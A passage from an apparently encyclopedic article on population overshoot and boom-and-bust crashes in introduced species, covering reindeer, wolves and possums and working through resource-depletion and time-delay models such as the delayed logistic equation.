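# Overshoot and resource depletion as a cause of invader population crashes

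## What overshoot is and what it requires

In ecology, overshoot is the growth of a population beyond the number its resources can support in the long term. The idea comes up most often with introduced species, which are animals and plants that people have brought to places where they did not live before. Some of these species multiply to enormous numbers and then collapse, a pattern invasion biologists call boom and bust. One common explanation is that the population depleted its food and starved. This fits some collapses well, but others had different causes, such as disease, a new competitor, hunters or one very bad winter, and a graph of population size over time can look much the same in every case.

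### The terms

A *consumer* is an organism that lives by using up a *resource*. On Coronation Island in southeastern Alaska, the consumers were wolves and the resource was deer. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes how two pairs of wolves released in 1960 grew to a population of 13 in four years. The deer grew scarce, and by 1968 only one wolf was left. Deer survived only in rough terrain and dense cover. Ecologists call a place where the consumer cannot reach the resource a *refuge*.

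Most of the theory of overshoot depends on the difference between two kinds of resource, stocks and flows. A *stock* is an amount that built up before the consumer arrived and that use reduces. One example is the lichen on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which introduced reindeer overexploited (Klein and Shulski, 2009, *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*). A *flow* is the amount newly supplied in each period, like the grass that grows every summer. A herd can live on both at once, so while the stock lasts, the herd can be larger than the flow alone could feed.

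*Carrying capacity*, written K, is the population size at which births and deaths balance, given the present resources, so a population that depletes its resources lowers its own carrying capacity. The *growth rate*, r, is how fast a population grows, per head and unit of time, when resources are not limiting. In *Density Dependence in Large Herbivores Inhabiting an Insular Nature Reserve*, Louw, Parrini and Marshal (2024) fitted growth models to two decades of counts from Telperion, a fenced nature reserve of 130 square kilometres in South Africa. Its owners have allowed no hunting or removal of game since wildlife returned there in the 1980s. One model estimated K for zebra at about 1,055 animals and r at 0.11 a year.

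*Density dependence* is a change in a population's birth or death rates caused by its own density. At Telperion, the number of young per adult fell among hartebeest and blesbok as the reserve filled with grazing animals. Density dependence can be hard to detect, and the growth models gave strong evidence of it for only one of the five species, the waterbuck.

An *irruption* is a rise in numbers to a peak followed by a steep fall, usually after a species arrives on new range. Brushtail possums, tree-living marsupials from Australia, probably colonised the Pararaki valley in New Zealand around 1915 to 1920. Thomas, Hickling and colleagues (1993), in *Long-term trends in possum numbers at Pararaki*, found from trapping records that possum numbers peaked in the late 1940s and had dropped by about 80% by 1965. The standard account of irruptions has four stages and ends with the population settling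 below its peak. Forsyth and Caley (2006), in *Testing the irruptive paradigm of large-herbivore dynamics*, wrote that support for this account had been largely anecdotal.

Writers use *crash* loosely for almost any big decline. In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005) proposed limiting the term to the loss of at least 30% of a population within one year. The Peary caribou of Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, which lost 83% of their number in 1996–97, meet this definition. The possums' irruption included a long decline, but it averaged about 8% a year, far below the 30% threshold.

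### Why the limit arrives suddenly

Growing populations multiply, and multiplication gives very little warning. Take a herd that grows by 32% a year, the average that Miller and colleagues calculate for the St. Matthew reindeer over 19 years. Its doubling time is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.32} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}$$

A herd growing 32% a year is 2.5 years from the limit when it reaches half the number its range can sustain, and five years away at a quarter of that number. A herd at a fraction *f* of the sustainable number needs ln(1/*f*)/ln 1.32 years to reach it. Starting from 1%, this takes between 16 and 17 years, and the herd stays below a quarter of the limit for more than 11 of them. A biologist who visited in the tenth year would find fat animals and plenty of food.

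If the herd keeps growing at the same rate after reaching the limit, it exceeds the sustainable number by 32% after one year and 74% after two, and reaches twice that number after two and a half. If every animal eats the same amount, the herd eats about as much during each doubling as it did in its whole history before. A food stock that is half gone and doesn't grow back will therefore last roughly another 2.5 years.

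All this assumes that growth does not slow on the way up. Sometimes it does. But in large herbivores the slowing can come very late. The zebra model at Telperion has the form

$$\text{growth per head} = r\left[1-\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right]$$

where N is the number of animals and θ sets how late the brake comes on. With θ = 1 the growth rate falls in a straight line as the herd fills its range. Louw and colleagues estimated θ at about 5.2 for the zebra. At half the carrying capacity, then, the herd would still grow at 97% of its full rate, and at 80% of capacity it would still grow at about 69%. The estimate is loose (the 95% interval runs from 1.75 to 15.55), and a model with no density dependence at all fitted the zebra counts equally well. Either way, the counts from the early years would have told a manager almost nothing about where the ceiling was.

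### The conditions for overshoot

Meadows, Randers and Meadows (2004), in *Limits to Growth*, a book about the human economy, say that every overshoot has the same three causes: growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in the response that should keep the system within the limit. They call these causes "necessary and sufficient". Their example is a driver approaching a red light. With a clear windscreen and good brakes, the car stops at the line. If the windscreen is fogged and a passenger has to call out where the light is, the car may roll past the line even though the driver is trying to stop.

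An animal population can overshoot only if it grows fast, a stock of resources or a delay hides the limit, and nothing else slows its growth first.

"Fast" here means fast compared with how quickly the resource regrows. Thomas and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that food controls numbers most strongly among large herbivores, those above 30 kg, with a growth rate (r) below 0.45 a year. These animals breed slowly compared with mice. A reindeer herd growing 32% a year has an r of only 0.28, but it can still increase faster than a plant that needs decades to regrow.

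While a stock of food lasts, the animals eat well, so their births and deaths don't yet reflect the smaller food supply that will follow. A delay can cause overshoot even without a stock. Calves born in a good year start breeding some years later, when the range may already be poor, so the population can keep growing after conditions have worsened. Ecologists use T for the *time lag* between a change in population size and its effect on population growth. The delayed logistic equation shows how large T must be for a population to overshoot.

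Overshoot also requires that nothing else holds the population down first, a condition that *Limits to Growth* leaves implicit. Predators, disease, emigration or fights over territory can all keep a population below the level at which food limits it. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, hypothesise that islands and lakes are especially prone to booms and busts because they may have fewer natural enemies, run short of local resources sooner and give a crowded population nowhere to go. Thomas and colleagues similarly suggest that social spacing may limit the possums' numbers today, but that the population may have grown too quickly for it to do so in the first decades after colonisation.

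Where one of the conditions is not met, a population can fill its range without overshooting. Most of the herds at Telperion grew from low numbers and then levelled off. They lived on grassland with fairly steady rain, and their growth rates were well under half that of the reindeer.

The outcome of overshoot depends on whether the excess population permanently damages the resource. Several times, people in New England have built more sawmills than the forests could supply. The mills used up the commercial timber and closed, and the forest grew back over decades. Meadows and her co-authors call this overshoot and oscillation. If grazing strips a pasture so bare that wind and rain carry off the soil, much less can grow back, which they call overshoot and collapse.

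### Telling depletion from other causes

The shape of a population curve doesn't show why the population fell. Strayer and colleagues list about nine mechanisms that can each produce a boom and a bust, and were struck by how often published analyses assumed the cause instead of demonstrating it. In many waters, for instance, zebra mussels boomed and then declined because a related invader, the quagga mussel, arrived a few years later and displaced them. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, concluded that competitors people introduced later had probably caused several crashes that looked spontaneous.

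Some reported busts may not have happened. Researchers usually measure a bust by comparing a population's highest count with a later low count. When Strayer and colleagues tried this on simulated populations with no underlying decline, they often found an apparent bust, because the highest count in noisy data is partly due to chance.

If a population decline is real, four kinds of evidence can help identify its cause: the animals' condition, their births, the state of their food and the timing of the deaths. The expected patterns differ by cause.

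| Cause of the fall | Body condition and births beforehand | Food | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Both worsen over several years | Measurably less, favourite plants first | Spread over several lean seasons |
| Severe weather | Normal until the event | Present but out of reach | Within weeks or months, often in neighbouring populations too |
| Disease | Often normal until infection | Unchanged or recovering | Follow the spread of infection |
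| Predation or culling | Steady or improving | Recovering, with fewer mouths to feed | Wounded carcasses or a record of kills |
| A later competitor | Both worsen | Shrinking, because another species takes it | Begin after the newcomer arrives |

The Pararaki possums show most of the signs in the first row. By 1957 browsing had locally wiped out a favourite food tree, the native fuchsia, and thinned many less palatable species. During the decline after the peak, observers saw possums feeding in daylight and on deer carcasses, and found others dead in their nests. When numbers dropped again in 1977, trappers found emaciated animals with very little fat and few young in the pouch. None of these observations would prove depletion alone, but together with the recorded loss of food trees they make a good case for it.

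Starvation alone does not prove overshoot. Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, broke open the long bones of dead reindeer and looked for marrow fat, which can persist for five years or more after death. Bones without fat show that the animal starved, but not whether the food was gone or buried under a metre of snow. Birth and survival rates can't separate these causes either, because crowding and bad weather lower both, as Gaillard, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2000) point out in *Temporal Variation in Fitness Components and Population Dynamics of Large Herbivores*. The case for overshoot therefore rests mainly on direct measurements of the vegetation and on records of the animals from the years before the crash, when the weather was ordinary.

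Identifying what kills an invader does not show that it reduces the population either. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% in the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because of blue crabs. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled to replace the dead.

### Ten years or one winter

A population that loses 90% of its members at a constant rate over ten years shrinks by about 21% a year, so it never crashes in the strict sense. Depletion readily explains such a decline. Food gets scarcer, fewer calves survive, old animals die a little sooner, and the smaller herd keeps grazing a range that has not recovered.

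For a population to lose the same 90% between November and April, healthy adults have to die, and in large herbivores the survival of adult females varies least from year to year. Miller and colleagues argue that only a very rapid change in the animals' surroundings can cause such a loss. They say they know of no density-dependent mechanism that could cause an extreme crash (more than 50% in a year) in the first year of a decline. They point to the Peary caribou, whose 83% loss began from a density of 0.03 animals per square kilometre, so crowding is very unlikely to have been the cause. Muskoxen on the same ranges, which eat different plants, crashed in similar proportions in the same years, and the apparent cause was snow and ice.

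The argument is good but not conclusive. A stock can run out in the middle of a winter, and a herd that doubles every 2.5 years can finish a half-eaten stock very quickly. There should be thin animals and missing calves in the seasons before, but how many depends on how long the animals could eat their fill.

Slow declines can also have mixed causes. On St. Paul Island, also in the Bering Sea, an introduced reindeer herd peaked in 1938 and had almost vanished by 1950. It lost less than 7% in the first year and 36% in the next. Near the end, when the density had fallen from 19 animals per square kilometre to about two, it lost an average of 68% a year for three years, and Miller and colleagues suspect that weather caused those final losses. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the possums' drop in 1977 had a combination of causes. Body weights had been falling for years, and severe weather may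 then have hit animals that were already in poor condition.

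## How a growing population runs down its food

Two equations are enough to describe depletion, one for the animals and one for the food. In *A Mathematical Model with Modified Logistic Approach for Singly-Peaked Population Processes*, Huzimura and Matsuyama used about the simplest pair that works to explain herds that rise to a single peak and then die out.

### A stock that nothing replaces

They begin with the logistic equation, the usual description of a population filling a space of fixed size:

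$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

In the logistic equation, a small herd grows at nearly its full rate r. Growth slows as the herd's size N approaches the carrying capacity K, and stops there. A herd that starts below a fixed K never passes it, so the equation cannot produce overshoot by itself.

Huzimura and Matsuyama therefore make K depend on the food. If X is the food left, in tons, and each ton supports b animals, then K = bX. Each animal eats a tons a year, and nothing regrows:

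$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{bX}\right), \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = -aN$$

As the herd eats, it reduces its carrying capacity, the number of animals its food supply can support. The carrying capacity barely changes while the herd is small, but falls as the herd grows. Once the herd's size reaches the carrying capacity, the herd can only shrink.

Here, "supports" refers to population growth, not to how many animals a ton of food can feed. The number b determines how much food must be standing on the range, per animal, for births to keep up with deaths. In the fit for St. Paul Island, described below, that is about nine tons per animal, or more than five years' rations. This requirement is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because animals that have to search for thinly scattered lichen might well stop breeding successfully long before they eat the last of it.

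The equations have an exact solution, which is simplest when ab = r. Consider the number of animals per ton of food, N/X. Its growth rate is the growth rate of the herd minus that of the food:

$$r-\frac{r}{b}\frac{N}{X}+a\frac{N}{X} = r \quad \text{when } ab = r$$

The two middle terms cancel, so the number of animals per ton of food grows at the constant rate r for as long as the herd lasts. The food available per animal therefore halves every (ln 2)/r years, whether the herd is growing, at its peak or declining.

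The herd peaks when N/X has climbed from its starting value, N₀/X₀, to b, which in this case equals r/a. That gives the time and size of the peak:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{rX_0}{aN_0}, \qquad N_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{rX_0}{ae}$$

where e is 2.718. The second formula is very slightly low, by less than 1% if the founding herd is small.

Suppose a herd starts with X₀ tons of food and each animal eats a tons per unit of time. If the herd grew at rate r without ever slowing, it would have eaten about aN/r tons by the time it numbered N, so it would run out of food on reaching rX₀/a animals. The real herd peaks almost exactly when this hypothetical herd would run out. By then, slower growth has held the real herd to 1/e, or about 37%, of the hypothetical herd's size, and the same share of the food remains.

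### The fit to St. Paul Island

The St. Paul reindeer herd began with 25 animals in 1911. Huzimura and Matsuyama set a at 1.64 tons a year and adjusted r, b and X₀ to fit the curve to the yearly counts. They got r = 0.182 a year, b = 0.111 animals per ton and X₀ = 37,000 tons. The product ab is then 0.182, the same as r, although they had not imposed this.

With these numbers rX₀/a is about 4,106 animals. Dividing by e gives a peak of about 1,500. The time is ln(4,106/25)/0.182, or 28 years. The actual herd peaked at 2,046 after 27 years. The exact solution gives the rest of the course:

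| Years after release | Animals | Food left (tons) | Animals that food supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 37,000 | 4,107 |
| 10 | 150 | 35,900 | 3,980 |
| 20 | 760 | 29,500 | 3,280 |
| 28 | 1,520 | 13,800 | 1,530 |
| 33 | 860 | 3,100 | 350 |
| 38 | 55 | 80 | 9 |

In year 20, the model herd still has 80% of its food, and the range could support four times as many animals. By year 28, the herd has stopped growing.

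Doubling the food stock to 74,000 tons doubles the peak to about 3,000 animals but delays it by only (ln 2)/0.182 = 3.8 years. Ten times the original stock would delay it by less than 13 years. Releasing 50 reindeer instead of 25 brings the peak forward by 3.8 years and leaves its size almost unchanged.

The figure of 37,000 tons is uncertain because nobody weighed the lichen. Huzimura and Matsuyama inferred the stock from the herd's rise and fall, after choosing a value for a based on an encyclopedia's figure for caribou, 4.5 kg of lichen a day. As they point out, multiplying a and X₀ by the same factor and dividing b by it leaves the population curve unchanged. They also mention that a Japanese deer eats 11 kg of grass a day. With that figure, the same counts would imply about 90,000 tons of lichen. Only combinations in which the factor cancels, such as the initial carrying capacity bX₀,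 don't depend on this guess.

They also fitted their model to reindeer on neighbouring St. George Island and white-tailed deer in a fenced reserve in Michigan. The fits imply that St. Paul began with eight times as much food as St. George on nearly the same area, which they take to mean St. Paul was more fertile. But the estimate of food comes from the size of the herds, so it can't also explain why one herd was bigger. The paper has no independent survey of the vegetation, which would settle the question.

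All three model curves peak below the observed peaks, by about 26% on St. Paul, 28% on St. George and 18% in Michigan. The year-by-year losses on St. Paul fit worse. The model herd loses under 2% in the first year after its peak and about 6% in the second, while the real herd lost 36% in its second year of decline. The model herd doesn't lose 30% in a single year, the threshold for a crash, until the seventh. Huzimura and Matsuyama say that hunting or weather might explain the deviations. The match is better towards the end. The model herd loses 57% in the tenth year after the peak and 65% in the eleventh, close to the real herd's final losses of 68% a year, which Miller and colleagues suspected were due to weather. So depletion can produce heavy losses at low density, at least in an equation that puts no upper limit on the death rate.

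On St. George and in Michigan, the fit gave ab well below r. Those herds stop growing while there is still a lot of food per head, then decline slowly, by about 10% a year in the St. George solution. When ab is greater than r, the animals run down the food further before their births and deaths respond, and food and herd both reach zero on a definite date.

Estimates of St. Paul's carrying capacity also differ. Scheffer, the biologist who published the counts, estimated that each reindeer needed 33 acres of lichen range year-round, so the island could support about 800. By that estimate, the herd peaked at two and a half times the carrying capacity. In the model, K starts at about 4,100, and the herd never exceeds that initial value. Both numbers can be right, because 4,100 is how many reindeer the untouched lichen could feed at that moment, while 800 is an estimate of how many the island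 could feed indefinitely. If the lichen didn't regrow at all, the island couldn't feed any reindeer indefinitely, and a herd of any size would count as overshoot.

### Food that regrows and food that arrives

Most food does come back, and how it comes back matters a great deal. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, distinguish resources that renew themselves, such as plants, from resources that arrive from outside, such as nutrients flowing into a tank of microbes. Written for a single resource, before anything eats it, the two are:

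$$\text{self-renewing: } \frac{dX}{dt} = cX\left(1-\frac{X}{X_{\max}}\right) \qquad \text{supplied: } \frac{dX}{dt} = s-\omega X$$

Here c is the rate at which a sparse resource regrows, s is the yearly delivery, and ω is the fraction that rots or washes away each year. At X = 0 the first expression is zero, because there are no plants to produce seedlings, but the second is still s.

Two hypothetical islands each have 500 tons of food when 40 animals arrive, and each animal eats one ton a year. On the first island, the food is a plant with c = 0.2, which regrows fastest, at 25 tons a year, when half the full stock (250 tons) is left. On the second, the food is seaweed, assumed not to rot, and the sea washes up 25 tons of it every year. Both herds eat more than is replaced, so the plant is gone after about 24 years and the seaweed after about 33.

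The following year, the second island receives another 25 tons, enough for 25 of the 40 animals. The first island receives nothing, and would receive nothing even if every animal had died the day before. Even if 5 tons of the plant survive, an ungrazed pasture takes 23 years to grow back to half its full size.

A living resource can be in danger well before it is gone. Suppose the owner of the first island keeps only 20 animals. If they start on a full pasture, the plant settles at about 362 tons and can supply the 20 tons they eat each year indefinitely. But below 138 tons the plant regrows by less than 20 tons a year, and the same 20 animals eventually eat all of it. A pasture at 150 tons would recover, but if a bad season cuts it to 130, the herd will destroy it. Schreiber (2001) gives this equation, logistic growth minus a constant removal, as a simple example of a system with more than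 one stable state, in which a small disturbance can have a large and lasting effect.

The example assumes that the herd finds and eats its 20 tons however scarce the plant becomes. Cui and colleagues instead assume that each animal's intake falls in proportion to the food remaining. Under that rule, a herd living on one plant cannot wipe it out, because the animals starve once the plant is too scarce for their intake to cover their upkeep. But the plant disappears if the share of it that the animals remove each year stays above c, and a second food can sustain enough animals to do that indefinitely. The Pararaki possums did much the same to the native fuchsia. With a supplied resource, more animals lower the balance point but never bring it to zero.

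Real grazers fall somewhere between the two rules, because animals search harder when food is scarce, up to a point. The difference affects the whole population. In *Further economics of Easter Island*, Pezzey and Anderies (2000) added a minimum consumption per person to a model of people living off a renewable resource. The overshoot became more extreme, and the steady state became less stable.

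A population living on a supplied resource can still collapse, even though the resource itself is safe from collapse. Suppose that 500 tons of food a year had drifted onto St. Paul, on top of the 37,000 tons already there. The drift alone would feed 500/1.64 = 305 reindeer. Any additional animals would be living on the *surplus*, the part of a stock that is not replaced on the consumers' timescale and feeds extra consumers only until it is gone. A larger surplus would make the eventual fall larger but would not change the number of reindeer the drift could feed.

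### Settling, swinging or collapsing

Putting regrowth into Huzimura and Matsuyama's food equation gives a model that Basener and Ross had proposed for the people of Easter Island:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{bX}\right), \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = cX\left(1-\frac{X}{X_0}\right)-aN$$

*Integrability of the Basener-Ross model with time-dependent coefficients* (Güngör and Torres, 2018) describes the model's resource as a "dynamic carrying capacity" and notes that the population can die out in a finite time, which many predator-prey models do not allow.

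The outcome depends on the food's growth rate c, the herd's growth rate r, and the rate ab at which a herd at its current carrying capacity eats the food down. In *Symmetries, Lagrangians and Conservation Laws of an Easter Island Population Model*, Nucci and Sanchini (2015) combine the equations for the herd and the food into one. Near the balance point, it has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring, with a stiffness that depends on c − ab and friction equal to r + c − 2ab.

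If c is less than ab there is no balance point, and both food and herd go to zero. If c is greater than ab, a balance exists at N = bX₀(1 − ab/c), and the friction decides whether the herd gets there. Positive friction damps the swings and the herd settles. Negative friction makes them grow. Swings of constant size need a friction of exactly zero, which no real herd will have for long, so lasting oscillation in this model is a knife edge between settling and collapse. Here is what happens to a small herd released on a full range with ab = 0.2 a year:

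| Regrowth c | Herd growth r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | any | Food and herd both vanish |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | Settles, after some swings, at a third of the initial carrying capacity |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | The first boom destroys the food |

Surprisingly, the slower breeder does the damage in the last row. In this model r also sets how quickly the herd shrinks when food is short, so a herd with a low r keeps eating for years after it should have declined. Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, reports that in the economic models he reviewed, collapse was inevitable unless the population grew slowly enough or the resource renewed itself fast enough. The point about fast renewal also applies here. Slow growth, however, protects the food only if the animals also eat it down slowly, and with ab fixed it makes the damage worse.

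*Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion more simply. It uses a single ratio, a society's ability to exploit trees divided by the trees' ability to regenerate, to measure how fast the society exhausts its trees and whether it can recover.

On St. Paul the fit gave ab = r, which reduces the two conditions to one. The herd settles if the food regrows faster than the herd does, and otherwise it collapses. For the herd to settle, the lichen would have needed a c above 0.182 a year. Huzimura and Matsuyama leave regrowth out because, according to the report they cite, grazed lichen there may take 15 or 20 years to recover, but that is short enough to matter over a 40-year history. If "recover" means growing back from 10% of the full stock to 90%, then 20 years corresponds to c = 0.22, which is above the threshold. With that value and their other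 numbers, the equations give a peak of about 2,100 reindeer, followed by a long decline to about 330 and a recovery towards 700. About 1,050 animals would still be alive twelve years after the peak, but the real herd had almost vanished by then. Either the lichen came back much more slowly, or something besides hunger was killing reindeer.

Raising the maximum size of a resource does not save a population that consumes it too fast. Nucci and Sanchini work through a case with c = 0.01, in which consumption outpaces regrowth and both the resource and the population die out. When they double the resource's maximum size from 20,000 to 40,000 and change nothing else, the resource and the population grow together for about a century, then fall steeply.

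Population declines are milder in models where intake falls as the resource becomes scarce. *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998) uses such a rule, and by Merico's account its model population peaks at about 10,000 around 1250 and drops to 3,800 by 1850 without dying out. Anderies and Bozicevic of Arizona State University have published the equations as code. With their parameter values, the population goes through a series of feasts and famines before settling at about 4,800 people, with half the resource intact. The resource would have to regrow about 18 times faster for these swings to disappear, which suggests that some overshoot is normal when people or animals depend on anything that grows as slowly as a forest.

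An invader can also reduce its food's ability to grow back. Basener and colleagues added rats to their Easter Island model, based on the hypothesis that introduced rats kept the palm forest from regrowing by eating its seeds. Animals that eat seeds or seedlings lower c, but the damage can go unnoticed for a generation because the grown plants are still standing.

Easter Island is weak evidence for this kind of collapse. Merico raises doubts about whether its people overshot and collapsed before Europeans arrived, though he doesn't dispute the deforestation. He and a colleague also showed why a good fit should be treated with caution. By changing a model's seven parameters within fairly small ranges, they reproduced an early collapse, a stable society destroyed by European diseases and a long, slow demise. The St. Paul fit is better in that it has only three free parameters, but it also has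 to match only a single rise and fall.

### Collapse with resources left

In all these models, a population that dies out has used up its food, or nearly so. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) found that a modelled population can die out with a large resource still untouched. The original HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) model divided a society into elites and commoners. This version has a single class that lives on a renewable resource, a non-renewable resource and a store of goods made from both. The population grows when stored goods per person exceed a threshold and shrinks when they fall below it.

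The amount that one person can extract in a given time has a ceiling. If x is the population, y the renewable resource and w the non-renewable one, then each person obtains

$$\frac{hy}{x+y} + \frac{gw}{x+w}$$

Even with unlimited resources these terms cannot exceed h and g.

In one simulation, h is 2.5 and g is 1, and each person has to consume about 1.67 for the population to hold steady. The renewable resource regrows at a rate of at most 1, but a large population can strip it at a rate approaching 2.5, and does so during the boom. The survivors then have only the non-renewable resource, which yields less than 1 per head however much of it is left. People consume 1 even when their stores are empty, so the stores cannot refill, and the population dies out before it has used up the resource. In a second run, g is only 0.5 and everyone consumes 1, so consumption exceeds the yield by even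 more.

Some of the resource is therefore left over only because the ceiling g is lower than what people need and they cannot raise it when they grow desperate. In the model, they cannot move workers from the fields to the mines or invent a better pump. If g were large, they would use up the non-renewable resource early. In another scenario, Badoual and colleagues find that raising g leads to a higher population and a more abrupt collapse. A larger initial deposit delays the collapse, and the system can appear to be in a steady state for a long time, but it still collapses when consumption per head exceeds h.

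What makes the first run a case of overshoot is that a steady state was available. The condition for one is that h must exceed what people consume, but not by more than the resource's maximum regrowth rate, and the run satisfies it. A population of about 0.08, in units where the full renewable resource is 1, could have lasted indefinitely. The boom carried the society too far past that level to come back to it. (In the simulations the renewable resource then stays at zero, although the paper's own analysis implies that it must eventually regrow once nobody is harvesting it.)

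The parameters are invented, and Badoual and colleagues say that realistic predictions about the present world are beyond the scope of the work. But the mechanism applies more widely than the society in the model. Plentiful lichen under a crust of ice is nearly useless to a reindeer in January, because the animal can dig out only a limited amount each day. Finding food on the range after a die-off therefore doesn't by itself rule out depletion, since the herd may have eaten all the food it could reach quickly enough to survive.

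Badoual and colleagues also tried to rescue the first society late in its decline. Cutting h from 2.5 to 1.4 at time 13 let the renewable resource recover, but the people kept consuming too much and still died out, though later. Cutting both h and consumption at time 13 brought the population to a steady state. If both cuts had come slightly later, the population would have died out.

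## How delay produces overshoot

A population can overshoot even when its food supply never shrinks, if its births and deaths respond late to crowding. Wangersky and Cunningham point out in *Time Lag in Population Models* that early models usually assumed a population adjusts instantly to changes in its surroundings, including those its own growth causes. The ordinary logistic equation makes the same assumption, so it can't produce overshoot.

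### The delayed logistic

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put a time lag into the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN(t)\left[1-\frac{N(t-T)}{K}\right]$$

N(t) is the number of animals alive now, and r is the rate at which they would multiply without crowding. The term in brackets reduces growth to account for crowding. It uses N(t − T), the number alive T years ago, so the herd's growth rate today depends on how crowded it was T years ago. K is a constant. When T = 0, the equation is the ordinary logistic equation.

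Hutchinson's example was the water flea *Daphnia*. Ruan (2006) explains in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* that clutch size depends on how much food there is when the eggs form, some time before they hatch. Meanwhile, other females are releasing young, which may take up all the remaining room before egg production slows.

A herd that reaches K keeps growing because the brake on its growth still depends on the herd's smaller size T years earlier. It stops growing exactly T years after passing K, when N(t − T) equals K. The herd then shrinks because N(t − T) is above K, and it keeps shrinking until T years after it drops back below K.

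The growth during those extra T years determines the height of the peak. Adding it up gives

$$N_{\text{peak}} = K\,e^{\,rT(1-m)}$$

where m is the average of N/K over the T years before the herd reached K. A herd that rushes up to K has a low m and overshoots a long way. Since m is always above zero, the first peak is always lower than K times e^{rT}.

Apart from the scale set by K, the equation's behaviour depends only on the product rT. There are two thresholds, and both come from looking at small departures from K. If X = N − K is small, the equation becomes

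$$\frac{dX}{dt} \approx -rX(t-T)$$

A smooth return to K would have the form X = e^{−st}. Putting this into the equation gives s e^{−sT} = r. The left side can't be larger than 1/(eT), whatever s is, so a smooth return is possible only if rT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that value the population swings around K.

The swings stop dying away at the second threshold, rT = π/2, or about 1.57. At this value the lag is exactly a quarter of a cycle, and a wave of constant size satisfies the equation. Above it, the swings settle into repeating cycles of fixed size, each lasting a little over 4T near the threshold. In the grazing model with regrowing food, lasting cycles required an exact balance between the growth rates, but here any rT above 1.57 produces them.

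This argument covers only small disturbances, but Edward Wright proved in 1955 that when rT is below 1.5, the population ends up at K from any positive starting size, as Ruan reports.

### One herd with three lags

Take a herd with r = 0.3 a year, close to the reindeer's 0.28, and let it grow from very low numbers. Solving the equation for three different lags gives:

| Time lag | rT | First peak | Afterwards |
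|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | None | Levels off at K |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.47 K | Falls to 0.72 K, rises to 1.19 K, eventually settles at K |
| 6 years | 1.8 | 2.44 K | Falls to 0.16 K, then keeps cycling about every 25 years |

A one-year lag helps the herd reach K sooner. As the herd nears K, the remaining gap shrinks by about 39% a year, compared with 26% without the lag, because the herd still grows at the faster rate set by its smaller size the year before.

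With a six-year lag, the herd loses 93% of its animals in less than 11 years. It loses only about 4% in the first year after the peak. The loss is fastest six years after the peak, at around 35% a year, when the brake on growth reflects the herd at its largest. That rate is just enough to count as a crash by the 30% definition.

In the lasting cycles, the ratio of peak to trough rises steeply with rT. It is 2.56 at rT = 1.6, about 12 at 1.8 and 2,930 at 2.5. For this herd, those values correspond to lags of 5.3, 6 and 8.3 years. Three extra years of delay therefore turn a moderate cycle into near-extinction, with a herd that peaked at 5,000 animals falling to fewer than two. In the equation, the population can include fractions of an animal and always recovers, but a real herd that small would probably die out by chance.

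Not every population with a long lag behaves this way. Part of the response to crowding is often immediate, as when animals fight over food, and only the rest is delayed. Ruan gives a version of the equation that includes both parts. If the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part, the population returns to its balance point however long the lag is, though it can still overshoot on the way.

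Removing animals also dampens the swings, because it lowers the effective growth rate. If hunters take animals at a rate of 0.05 a year from the herd with the six-year lag, r drops from 0.3 to 0.25 and rT from 1.8 to 1.5, which is below the threshold for lasting cycles. Liz (2014) describes the same effect in a logistic model with discrete time steps, where more harvesting stabilises an unstable population and narrows its swings until overharvesting drives it extinct.

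### Where the lag comes from

The most obvious source of delay is the time young animals need to grow up. Breeding once a year instead of continuously adds another short delay. Forsyth and Caley note that in a yearly logistic model with no other lag, a population irrupts only if r is above 2, which is far higher than any estimate for a large herbivore.

Body reserves also delay the response. An animal with stored fat or other nutrients can survive and even reproduce for a while after its food has become too scarce to support it, so its death or failed pregnancy shows up in the counts a season or more after the shortage began.

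The food itself can respond late. Plants that are grazed hard this summer may produce fewer leaves next summer, after the animals that grazed them have already bred. Grazing can also lower the quality of the food. *Moving forward in circles* (Barraquand, Louca and colleagues, 2017), a review of population cycles, discusses the snowshoe hare, whose numbers rise and fall every 9 to 11 years across the northern forests of North America. When hares browse plants, the plants produce chemical defences. In one model, these defences slow the hares' recovery after a decline, and this lag gives the cycle its correct length. Predators are still the main driver of the cycle, however.

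Stress passed from mothers to their young may also cause a delay. According to one hypothesis that Barraquand and colleagues review, hares chronically stressed by predators give birth to young with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol. This would keep reproduction low for about three years after the predators have declined. Quantitative models of the effect were still lacking in 2017.

At the reindeer's growth rate of 0.28, a lag above 1.3 years produces overshoot, and one above 5.6 years produces lasting cycles. The time calves take to mature could plausibly explain a lag of 1.3 years, but hardly one of 5.6. When Forsyth and Caley fitted the delayed logistic to real herds, the best-supported fits had lags of five to twelve years. Lags that long probably reflect slow changes in the vegetation more than the animals' life cycle. If so, T indirectly represents the effect of depletion,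 which the equation doesn't include.

A single fixed T is also a simplification, because the effects of past crowding are spread over a range of years. More elaborate models use a weighted average of past population sizes.

### Nicholson's blowflies

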